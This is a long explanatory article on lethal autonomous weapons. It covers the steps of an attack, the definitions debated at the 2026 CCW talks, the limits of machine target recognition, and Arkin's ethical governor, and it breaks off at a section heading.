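# Lethal autonomous weapons: where to limit the machine's part in killing, and who should set the limit

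## What an autonomous weapon is and how an attack is decided

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. An ordinary armed drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot on the ground picks the target and fires. Diplomats call autonomous weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. Navies have had them since about 1980 in a narrow role, mainly against incoming missiles. Better sensors and machine learning now make it possible to use them against more kinds of target, and in places where civilians live.

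The dispute about these weapons is mainly about which parts of a decision to kill may be given to a machine, and who should decide this. The candidates are commanders, lawyers, governments, the companies that supply the technology, and the engineers who know what the machine can and cannot do.

An autonomous weapon "decides" to attack only in the sense that a chess program decides on a move. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this comparison in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. People write the chess program and start it, but they do not choose its moves. Within minutes it reaches positions nobody has seen before and computes a move from what is on the board. The weapon likewise needs no will or awareness. It calculates from what its sensors detect after launch, which the person who launched it could not have known.

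### The steps of an attack

Armed forces break an attack into steps, though the names vary between manuals. The seven steps used here are find, identify, track, select, decide, strike and assess. Suppose a brigade wants to stop an enemy gun that is shelling it from somewhere behind a wood.

A person or a device must first find the gun. Analysts used to do this by watching video. Software now does much of this work. The American programme Project Maven, for example, runs image recognition over drone footage and satellite pictures to pick out objects of interest. People still decide what to look for. Aurel Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that NATO's member governments decide which sets of targets may enter the process.

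To *identify* a target can mean two things, and delegations in Geneva misunderstood each other over the word for much of a week in September 2025. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records that some meant drawing up a target profile, a description in terms of sensor data of what the weapon is set to attack, while others meant recognising an object that fits the profile. People generally draw up the profile, but a machine can recognise a match.

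To *track* the gun is to follow it after it has been identified, so that the weapon hits the same object. Machines have long done this.

To *select* is to choose this gun over other candidates. In a planned operation, headquarters staff move each candidate through a series of lists as they check the intelligence, review whether an attack would be legal and rank the candidate against the others. A commander then approves the final list. When the target is fleeting, a few people in one room may do all of this in quick succession. A machine at this step compares the objects that fit its profile and ranks them.

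Then someone with the authority must *decide*: confirm that the gun is a lawful target, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the rules of engagement and give the order. An autonomous weapon has no separate decision step. On Sari's account, a match with the profile serves as both validation and approval, which is why so much depends on the profile.

The *strike* has been partly automatic since the Second World War. A homing torpedo or missile steers itself onto a moving target, but the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* points out that a person chose that target and the munition only carries out the choice. The last step is to *assess* whether the gun is out of action, whether anyone else was hurt, and whether to fire again. A person watching a video feed can do this, and a radar can do it for simple targets.

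Sari concludes from this sequence that target selection is a process rather than a single act. People and machines apply political, military and legal filters in turn, and the pool of candidate targets shrinks. A machine could in principle do any of these tasks, but no existing system does them all, and a weapon in flight can take on only those near the end because it has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters. Even the most autonomous weapon in service therefore depends on human choices. But those choices are of categories, such as "enemy self-propelled guns", and the weapon kills the crew of one particular gun. Most of the argument is about whether choosing a category is enough.

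A decision-support system works on the same early steps, but it only proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. Israel's Habsora, for instance, reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. It is not an autonomous weapon, because at least one human decision comes between its output and the strike.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in this sequence. With a person *in the loop*, the machine may find, identify and track a target and even recommend an attack, but it cannot strike until someone approves. With a person *on the loop*, the machine continues through to the strike unless someone stops it. With a person *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the attack, perhaps because the weapon has no link to its operators or because the attack happens too fast.

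An attack does not happen if an operator in the loop is distracted, confused or dead, but it goes ahead if the operator is only on the loop. For this reason, the American definition counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, according to the 2023 wording reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023). An override is also useful only if the operator has enough time to use it.

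A weapon's place in the loop can depend on how its user configures it. Sari gives the example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In standard use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb before release. The manufacturer says the buyer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. The loop describes only the last steps of an attack. A person may approve every strike without knowing how the target profile was made, and a weapon entirely out of the loop may be confined to one stretch of empty sea.

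### Three older weapons

Weapons became autonomous gradually, and the sea mine is the oldest familiar example. A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, while an influence mine, in wide use since the Second World War, explodes when it senses a ship's magnetism or noise. The people who lay a mine choose its location, but its trigger determines when it explodes and therefore who the victim is, possibly years later. Sari denies that this is selection, because a mine merely reacts, without applying discriminating criteria or making a comparison. That fits the land mine well, but a sea mine set to ignore small craft and explode under large ones does apply a crude criterion, so the distinction is less clear for sea mines.

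The ship's close-in defence gun does more, carrying out almost the whole sequence of an attack. The best-known model, the Phalanx, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The crew decides when to switch it on. The gun's radar and computer then search the sky, work out which objects are threats, track them, fire, and check whether the target is destroyed, with no input from the crew during the engagement. Most people find the gun tolerable because of its surroundings. It shoots at missiles and aircraft close to the ship, and an enemy missile is a military objective *by nature*, meaning that it is always military, whoever is near it. Whether the gun is an autonomous weapon at all depends on the definition; Britain argued in 2018 that it detects targets within parameters set by its controller and does not select them.

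The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, without needing to know where any radar is. It compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of hostile types and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People have decided beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and specified what their signals look like and how close a match must be, but the weapon selects which radar to attack, where and when. An ordinary anti-radar missile uses much the same sensor, but its crew fires it at a radar they have already chosen.

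The Harpy's task is, if anything, simpler than the gun's, because it recognises its target by the same signal that makes it a target. But the gap between the last human choice and the explosion has grown from seconds and a few kilometres for the gun to as much as two and a half hours and hundreds of kilometres for the Harpy, and circumstances can change in that time. The International Committee of the Red Cross observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision, but it warns that these constraints are loosening.

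### Why armed forces want autonomy

Speed is the oldest reason for making weapons autonomous, and the hardest to dispute. Nobody can react quickly enough to stop an anti-tank rocket already in flight, so armies fit vehicles with systems that detect and intercept rockets on their own. According to a 2017 World Economic Forum article, more than thirty nations were using supervised autonomous defences for ships, vehicles and bases. The need for speed supports autonomy in defences against threats that arrive in seconds, but it gives little support to autonomy in a weapon that circles for two hours looking for a target.

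The better argument for autonomy in that kind of weapon is that an aircraft deep in enemy territory may have a poor radio link to its pilot, or none once the enemy starts jamming. Its owners might therefore want it to choose new targets itself, but they could still restrict it to fixed targets that people approved before take-off, as they do with cruise missiles.

If every drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the size of an attack. If drones need no supervision, one person can launch as many as the budget allows. This scale attracts militaries, but Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology, considers it the main danger because it would turn small, cheap anti-personnel weapons into weapons of mass destruction.

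Finally, machines can go where soldiers would die. Russell scorns the broader claim that robot armies would fight each other and spare everyone. If that were so, he says, we could settle wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the destruction. This answers the claim about whole wars, but not a commander's wish to avoid sending a crew against an air-defence battery. American and British delegates also argue that automatic identification can protect civilians because it can be more accurate than a frightened person. Whether it can depends partly on what machines can be programmed to recognise.

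### What the laws of war require

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, apply to attacks with any weapon. Three of their duties bear most on autonomous ones.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how this can go wrong when an army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, which makes the bus a lawful target for a time. A weapon sent to attack the bus while it is carrying soldiers may arrive after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

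*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the soldiers are still aboard but the bus is outside a crowded clinic, the attack may be unlawful even though the target is lawful. There is no formula for "excessive". The World Economic Forum article distinguishes factual questions, such as whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake, from such judgements, which are much harder to program.

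*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to meet the other two duties. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose a weapon and method that keep civilian harm low. With the bus, that might mean looking again just before firing, or waiting until it has left the clinic. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the attacker must make a real effort but does not have to guarantee the result.

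These duties fall on people and states. A chairman's summary of the Geneva talks, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists among the points on which states might agree that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". A person who picks the target can verify it and weigh the harm before launching, but if the weapon picks it, nobody knows at launch which object it will strike or who will be nearby. The ICRC, as Sari reads it, still wants the operator to complete the verification before launch. Sari replies that this is impossible, because the duty concerns the actual object attacked and can't be completed until that object has been selected. If Sari is right, either the weapon carries out part of a legal duty on its user's behalf, or its user may send it only where the result of that verification is certain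 in advance.

### From the first warnings to the text of 2026

Academics raised concerns about autonomous weapons before most governments did. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by such a weapon, and in the same year the computer scientist Noel Sharkey called for international rules. The United States wrote the first detailed national policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated 21 November 2012. Its stated purpose, which FAS quoted at the time, was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles locally against sudden or massed attack, but not to select human beings as targets. Uses outside its stated policies needed approval from senior officials. Neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 revision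 requires a person in the loop, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which counts the widespread belief that the directive does among the myths.

Diplomacy began a year later, in 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. The CCW restricts particular weapons, and its members decide by consensus. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2017. Separately, 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban. The expert group adopted guiding principles in 2019, failed to agree on substantive recommendations in 2021, and from 2024 worked on a single draft that its Dutch chairman repeatedly revised.

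On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries took part in the consensus. The text is not a treaty, and it left the CCW's review conference in November to decide whether to negotiate one. According to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published in EJIL: Talk!, the text describes the weapons concerned as a combination of weapons and technical components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, and without intervention by a human being operating the system. Sari calls this description a mixed success. Read literally, it could cover a distant sensor merely because its data might one day feed into an attack.

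## Deciding which weapons the limit applies to

Anyone who wants to limit autonomous weapons has to define them first, and the definition can determine the outcome before anyone drafts a rule. Every government could sign an outright ban on machines that learn for themselves and that nobody can switch off, because no armed force owns one and so none would have to give anything up. But if the ban covered every device that picks a target and fires, it would include the guns that have protected warships from missiles since 1980, and the navies that depend on them would not sign.

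Delegations in Geneva disagree about how broadly to define these weapons. According to the chair's summary of the first session of 2025, which Sari quotes, some wanted a broad description so that no weapon would be left out, while others wanted a narrower one because they feared regulating weapons they already use lawfully. Both worries are reasonable, but how much a broad definition restricts depends on the rules that go with it. The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly but applies less scrutiny to ship defences. The ICRC also defines them broadly but wants to ban only some of them. Rules can't make up for a definition that is too narrow, because they don't apply to weapons outside it.

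### Four definitions

The American definition is the oldest of the four, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition in the debate back to the Pentagon's 2012 text. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation without an operator doing anything more. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because the difference is who selects the target, the same missile can fall into either category depending on how it is used. According to an American working paper of September 2025, when a homing missile locks on after launch, the operator normally fires it where it should find the target the operator has in mind. Sari points out that if the operator widens the search area until the missile may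 attack any member of a class of targets, the missile starts to do the selecting.

Sari's paper, which has references as late as August 2026, still takes the American definition from the version of the Pentagon's directive dated 25 January 2023. Whether the Pentagon should change the definition is in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update, at a time when the department is pushing AI into its weapons and there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons". At least one part of the wording needs repair, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what its makers or users *intend*. A drone fits both definitions if its software could choose a target but its operators mean to use it only on targets they have marked.

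The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words as the American directive, as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. But the ICRC gives the verbs a wide meaning. In 2015 it explained that "select" means searching for, detecting, identifying, tracking or selecting a target, and that "attack" means using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying one. A weapon can therefore meet the definition without killing or even hurting anyone. The American directive exempts mines, whereas the ICRC has called them rudimentary autonomous weapons.

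China's definition is far narrower. In a position paper for the expert group in April 2018, it listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five, none in service qualifies. The duty of distinction already outlaws weapons that kill regardless of target, so a ban on what China describes would forbid almost nothing new. China made the list easier to defend in 2022, when it used the same five features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and classed those that stay under human control as "acceptable". It is reasonable to want a short list of banned weapons, and such a list would help states avoid limits on other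 weapons only if it also determined which weapons they will discuss at all.

The fourth definition, in paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements, describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and must do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and without "intervention by a human being operating the system". The meaning of most of these phrases is hard to judge without knowing their history.

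### How paragraph 25 came by its wording

The expert group's first provisional wording, from August 2024, covered systems able to identify, select and engage a target, and also systems that could "support the accomplishment of these tasks", a phrase that might have included decision-support software. The group had dropped that phrase by November 2024, when it provisionally settled on a system able to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

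Delegations then argued about "and/or". If the definition joins the verbs with "and", a weapon falls outside it if a person performs any one of the functions. For example, a government could seat an officer at a screen to approve whatever the machine proposes, and say that the machine does not select. If the definition uses "or", it may cover ordinary guided missiles. Supporters of "and" cited the group's 2019 report, although Sari notes that the report uses "or".

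In May 2025 the chair tried to end the argument by deleting "identify", reasoning that nobody can select a target without identifying it. Some states objected that identifying and selecting are separate phases of an attack. The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection since 2015, proposed restoring the word and defining it to mean that the system scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a target profile set beforehand. The December 2025 draft restored the word but left out the definition. When the chair presented this draft to observers in January, some said the change could still narrow the scope (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

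They had good reason to worry. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates: to detect that something is there, to confirm that it is the intended target, to match it to a profile, to draw up the profile, and to judge that it is a lawful target. If the word means matching a profile, the Harpy identifies radars. If it means judging lawfulness, a government can argue that no machine does this. The definition would then cover no weapons, because its verbs are now joined by "and" and a weapon must do everything listed. Sari would rather go back to "select and engage", treat identification as part of selection, and ask which tasks people do before activation and which the machine does afterwards. This would remove the loophole, but states would still have to agree on how much of the work people must do for a weapon to fall outside the definition.

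The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dealt with part of that question. It defines the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, and under a separate clause, a system still counts even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without such a clause, every autonomous weapon might fall outside the definition, since people always decide what goes into the target profile.

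In March 2026 some delegations objected that the description could now extend to fire-and-forget and homing missiles. The chair's team added a sentence to exclude them, and by June it excluded any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This helps exclude the missiles, but it doesn't make clear what counts as a specific group. Four tanks on an operator's screen are one, but the sentence leaves open whether "all the tanks in this valley" are too. A government that says they are would exclude most autonomous weapons from the definition. Sari reads the sentence as referring to the concrete objects of the attack and not their category, which is the only reading under which the definition has any practical effect.

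The main sentence of paragraph 25, as the group adopted it in September, does not mention target parameters, but it does require the missing intervention to be by a person "operating the system". Someone who wrote a target profile months earlier is not operating the system when the weapon strikes, so the adopted wording supports the same reading as the December clause.

Organisations that want a treaty have accepted the description. The ICRC called it "workable and principled" in August, while it was still a draft, and asked states not to narrow it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts it among the positive elements of a report that Russia, the United States and others had weakened in other parts.

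### "Operating together" and "capable of"

Sari's objection in EJIL: Talk! starts with the removal of the word "integrated". A weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. Because the battery did not need the station, the station was not part of the weapon while the draft required functional integration. The new phrase is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may notice an object, a program elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest launcher may fire, with different machines filling these roles an hour later. All of them operate together, so nobody can list in advance what belongs to the autonomous weapon.

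In Sari's view, the words "capable of" make this worse because they could bring in the distant sensor. States might then have to put a radar or a piece of software through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, even though neither is a weapon. Sari does not think a wide scope is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the delegations intended one.

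The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had already told delegations on 31 August 2026 that the new formula "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations might interpret differently. This is only partly reassuring, because if delegations interpreted "functionally integrated" differently, they had not agreed on how closely a component must be tied to a weapon, and a vaguer phrase lets them go on disagreeing.

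The point about capability is weaker on its own. In paragraph 25, the whole combination must be capable of engaging a target, and a distant radar cannot do that by itself. The December draft also said "can", which is no narrower than "capable of". The problem comes from pairing a test of capability with a loose idea of what the combination contains. Negotiators could fix it by counting a component only if the weapon needs it to identify, select or engage a target.

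### Whether the weapon has to kill

A May 2025 draft defined "lethal" as "the capacity to cause death to a person". In September 2025 the chair dropped this definition as unnecessary and replaced "death" with "loss of life". The December draft used the new phrase to keep the scope wide. Under that draft, a weapon still counted as a lethal autonomous weapon even if someone could use it only to damage objects or to injure people. In paragraph 25, "loss of life" is now in the main sentence, where it could narrow the scope.

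It makes better sense to read "capable of" as applying to the whole phrase, so that a weapon qualifies if it is able to kill, whether or not a particular attack does. This reading also agrees with the December clause. On a stricter reading, a weapon would qualify only if its attack killed someone, so nobody could tell before the attack whether the rules applied, and rules about how to prepare an attack would be useless. Even on the broader reading, an interceptor that could destroy only uncrewed drones would fall outside paragraph 25, while the American and ICRC definitions would cover it.

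### Five weapons under four definitions

The table shows how each wording would apply to five weapons and systems. No court or treaty body has ruled on these cases, so several entries are open to argument.

| | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | China, 2018 | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Exempt | Yes, a rudimentary one | No: it does not learn | Disputed: it may not "select" |
| Ship's defence gun | Yes, with supervision | Yes | No: the crew can stop it | Yes, if it can hit crewed aircraft |
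| Loitering munition (Harpy) | Yes | Yes | No: it does not learn and attacks only radars | Yes |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a marked target | No: semi-autonomous | No | No | No, unless it can also pick a target itself |
| Decision-support system | No | No | No | Not alone, but perhaps as part of a weapon |

Sea mines cause the most disagreement. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines among the weapons with autonomous functions, and a sea mine belongs with them under the ICRC's broad meaning of "select". It also comes closer to China's list than any newer weapon here, because it kills, works alone and may be impossible to call back. Whether paragraph 25 covers it depends on whether ignoring small craft counts as selecting. The United States has argued that the group need not deal with mines, because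 the CCW's Amended Protocol II already regulates them. That argument is fair for land mines, but the protocol expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea.

The disagreement over the ship's gun is about supervision and whom the gun might kill. The American definition includes the gun because a crew member who can only interrupt it has not selected a target, while China's excludes it because someone can interrupt it. Under paragraph 25, it matters whether the gun can kill people. A gun that shot only at missiles would kill nobody, but the Phalanx can also fire at aircraft, which may have a pilot. Britain could still reply, as it did in 2018, that the gun detects targets without selecting them. Even if paragraph 25 covers the gun, that alone does not make it unlawful, so the navies' fear is about what a later treaty might forbid.

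The Harpy is the clearest case. Three of the four definitions include it because the munition itself selects which radar it will hit. A government could contest the Harpy's inclusion under paragraph 25 only by claiming that "hostile radars in this area" is a specific group of targets that its operators have determined. China's definition excludes even the Harpy, so a ban based on that definition would change little.

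The definitions agree on the marked drone as long as it only follows the object its pilot chose. But the drone might lose sight of that vehicle behind a barn and then see a similar one come out. If its software requires it to break off, a person has still selected every target it can hit. If the software allows it to attack the second vehicle because it resembles the first, the drone has selected a target itself. Two drones that look identical can therefore be classified differently, and only someone who knows their software can tell which is which.

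A decision-support system applies no force, so all four definitions exclude it when it stands alone. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reached the same conclusion about the characterization in an earlier rolling text, but reported that some people think such software raises similar legal and ethical concerns. The entry under paragraph 25 is less certain because that paragraph is worded more loosely. If an army connects its targeting software to armed drones in a way that lets the software send them to attack without anyone's approval, the combination can do everything the paragraph describes. It might still meet the definition even if an officer approves each strike in practice, because the test is what the combination can do.

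## Whether a machine can be programmed to choose targets lawfully

To choose a target lawfully, a machine would have to recognise a kind of object, such as a self-propelled gun, from sensor data, and then judge whether attacking that particular gun at that moment is lawful. Even if the object is an enemy gun, its crew may have climbed out to surrender, or there may be a crowded hospital ward on the other side of a wall. Engineers can measure how well machines recognise objects, and this has improved enormously. They find it much harder to define a correct legal judgement in a form they could test.

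### Recognising a kind of object

A target profile can be simple, like the Harpy's library of radar signals. But nobody can write out by hand what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light, or half covered with branches, so engineers train a model on many labelled pictures. The profile then consists of the label "tank" and a very large set of numbers inside the model, which nobody can read as a description. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that, with radar pictures, the software first detects places where a target might be and then classifies what is there.

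The model gives each object a score for how well it fits the profile. Someone has to choose a confidence threshold, the score at which the weapon will treat an object as a target. An enemy vehicle that scores below the threshold is a missed target, and any other object that reaches it is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Only a better model or better sensors can reduce both. A score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance that the object is a target only if someone has checked that nine in ten objects with that score were targets.

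Consider an invented case. A weapon watches a stretch of country with 1,000 vehicles in it, of which 20 belong to the enemy. Its maker has found in tests that it detects 95% of enemy vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of all others. It will therefore detect 19 of the 20 enemy vehicles. It will also pick out 2% of the other 980, which is about 20. Roughly half of its detections are wrong, and if it attacks whatever it detects, about half of the vehicles it hits will not be the enemy's. The share of detections that are right is

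(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.49

where the first 0.02 in each product on the left is the enemy's share of the traffic and the last 0.02 is the false-alarm rate. The maker's figures are perfectly honest. There are simply 49 other vehicles for every enemy one, so a small error rate among the many produces as many detections as a high success rate among the few.

Moving the threshold changes the balance. The rates in this table are also invented, but they move together in the way real ones do.

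| Threshold | Enemy vehicles detected | Enemy vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (99% detected, 6% false alarms) | about 20 | about 0 | about 59 | 75% |
| Middle (95%, 2%) | 19 | 1 | about 20 | 51% |
| High (80%, 0.5%) | 16 | 4 | about 5 | 23% |
| Very high (50%, 0.05%) | 10 | 10 | about 0.5 | 5% |

With this model, an attacker who wants no more than 5% of detections to be wrong has to miss half of the 20 enemy vehicles. To keep errors that low and still find 19 of them, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Choosing the threshold means weighing the lives of people in other vehicles against the damage that missed enemies may do, so it is not really an engineering decision. A commander whose troops are under fire from those 20 vehicles has an obvious reason to set the threshold low.

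A second look at each vehicle has limited value because the weapon's errors are not independent. A milk tanker that resembles a missile launcher from above will probably resemble one again a minute later. If the errors were independent, requiring two detections would reduce false alarms from about 20 to less than one.

The surroundings matter at least as much as the model. Over an area with 20 enemy vehicles and only 10 others, the same weapon would average 19 correct detections and 0.2 wrong ones. An error rate is therefore of little use for judging the danger to civilians without an estimate of how many civilian objects the weapon will scan.

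### When the battlefield differs from the training pictures

The calculations above assume that the weapon does as well in the field as in its tests. It will often do worse, because a model learns whatever distinguishes the labelled groups in its training pictures, and this may not be the target itself.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports a test with MSTAR, a standard collection of radar pictures of military vehicles. The researchers blanked out the middle of each picture, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin border of ground. From the border alone, a network named the right type of vehicle 73.3% of the time, about seven times as often as chance, evidently because the ground differed from one type of vehicle to the next. The vehicle alone was enough for a score of 98.5%, but a network could score well without using it.

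The same researchers then tested the effect of changing the scene, using a newer collection with 40 types of vehicle. The network was right 96.8% of the time in places it had seen during training and 22.8% of the time in new ones. Background explains only part of the drop, because a network shown only the vehicle still reached just 30.8% in the new places. Naming one of 40 types is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so a weapon with a coarser task might lose much less accuracy. Still, testing only in familiar places would not have revealed the drop.

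*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes some relevant ways in which conditions can change. Snow, dust or a low sun may change the pictures themselves. For *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025) built six sets of simulated aerial pictures, each with its own weather, and a baseline detector for each set. Researchers can use these to measure how much worse detectors perform in weather they were not trained on.

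The mix of objects may also change while each kind looks the same. Suppose 15 of the 20 enemy vehicles in the example withdraw. The same detector now makes about five correct detections and still makes about 20 wrong ones, so four in five are wrong. The correct label can also change while the picture stays the same, as with the bus that carries soldiers one day and civilians the next. If the curtains are drawn, even a better camera will not show who is inside.

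Ideally, a weapon would stop when its model became unreliable, but this is difficult to detect because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common way of estimating a radar detector's performance from its own outputs tends to overestimate it when conditions change. The paper offers a better estimate, which compares the pattern of outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. That may help when the weather changes, but an enemy can change conditions on purpose with decoys, camouflage and jamming, and can keep trying until something works.

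### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked what else a lawful machine would need if recognition were good enough. He and his colleagues called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research, though they expected technology to meet it eventually. In about 2009, with money from the US Army Research Office, they built a prototype in simulation called the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out.

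Its rules are of two types. One type consists of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which forbid attacks on hospitals, on cultural property and outside the mission area. Each prohibition is a logical formula. For example, if the statements "the target is recognised" and "the target is close to a cultural landmark" are both true, the attack is forbidden. Constraints from the laws of war are stored in permanent memory and can be changed only with special two-key permission, while those for a particular mission are stored in temporary memory.

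Constraints that require an attack come from the rules of engagement, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". They make the design more cautious, because the governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies *and* at least one obligation does. If the rules don't cover an object, the machine doesn't attack it.

Before firing, the software turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements about the target and compares these with the constraints. The target must also score above a certainty threshold that someone sets for the mission. If the governor blocks the attack, it reports the constraint responsible so that the planning software or a human commander can revise the plan.

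An attack that passes this check goes to the damage estimator, which predicts the casualties and damage for combinations of the available weapons and release positions and selects the least harmful one that would still work. It then checks the result against a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. At the lowest level of necessity, an attack may proceed only if it would cause no collateral damage, while at the highest, even high damage is allowed. Arkin's group described the values in the table as purely hypothetical.

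The governor's procedure runs only while someone has assumed responsibility for the mission. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a prototype "responsibility advisor" for this purpose and consider what follows if an operator may override the machine. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally.

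In a hypothetical strike, a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to stop ammunition trucks on a valley road. She accepts responsibility, marks the mission area on a map and sets the military necessity at 2 out of 5. The aircraft finds three trucks, which score 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90. But they have stopped beside a chapel marked on the map as cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

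Ten minutes later the trucks are on the open road near a farmhouse. No prohibition applies, and the trucks fall under the order to engage ammunition convoys. The estimator rejects the largest weapon because it would bring down the farmhouse, which counts as medium damage. A smaller weapon from another direction would spare the house but might kill someone in a car parked nearby. This counts as low damage, which the table permits at level 2. The aircraft fires the smaller weapon, and its log records the score, the constraints, the estimate and the commander's name.

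Arkin's group published a similar result. In their simulation, an aircraft attacked a convoy standing between a hospital and an apartment building. The governor's solution spared both buildings but risked killing someone in a parked taxi.

The logic in these cases is sound, but the difficult judgements were supplied to the governor as labels or numbers (0.93, "chapel", 2, "low"). If villagers turned the farmhouse into a clinic yesterday and nobody updated the map, the governor will still treat it as a farmhouse. It can reliably enforce a judgement that people have already made, but this does not require an autonomous weapon. An armed force could fit the same check to a drone with a human pilot and have it block the pilot's unlawful shots. When Hyman asked whether the Pentagon meant to use the governor, Arkin replied, "You have to ask them." No armed force seems to have been in a hurry to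 adopt it.

### Could a machine behave better than a soldier?

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, assumes that people will go on fighting wars and argues that armed robots could reduce the harm to civilians. He says soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger, exhaustion and the wish to avenge a friend, none of which a machine feels. A machine also doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. If it cannot identify a figure in a doorway, it can wait, or move closer and risk destruction.

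This claim is about how machines would perform relative to human soldiers. Arkin does not expect any machine to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", as quoted in lecture slides at Tufts University. His publisher, Routledge, says that the first steps towards robots that outperform soldiers ethically are within reach. The philosophers Simpson and Müller give this comparison some support. They argue that some malfunctions by lethal robots could be morally permissible, because imposing a risk of error on others can be acceptable. We accept such risks from other dangerous machines. Whether a lawful killing by a machine might still be wrong is a separate question.

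The point about self-preservation is a good one, and it is strongest at a checkpoint, where a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier has two seconds to decide whether to fire on an approaching car. But the alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a distant drone pilot, who is in no danger either and can wait just as long. Remote control already provides much of the benefit, so any further advantage of autonomy has to come from something else, such as faster or more accurate recognition.

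A machine's lack of anger removes a cause of massacres, but a soldier may also hold fire out of pity or refuse an order out of disgust, and a machine will do neither unless someone programs it to. Many of the worst crimes in war were policy rather than loss of control, and a governor gives no protection against a government that deliberately writes bad constraints. A fault in a target profile is also present in every copy of the weapon, whereas one soldier's bad judgement affects the people in front of that soldier.

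### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

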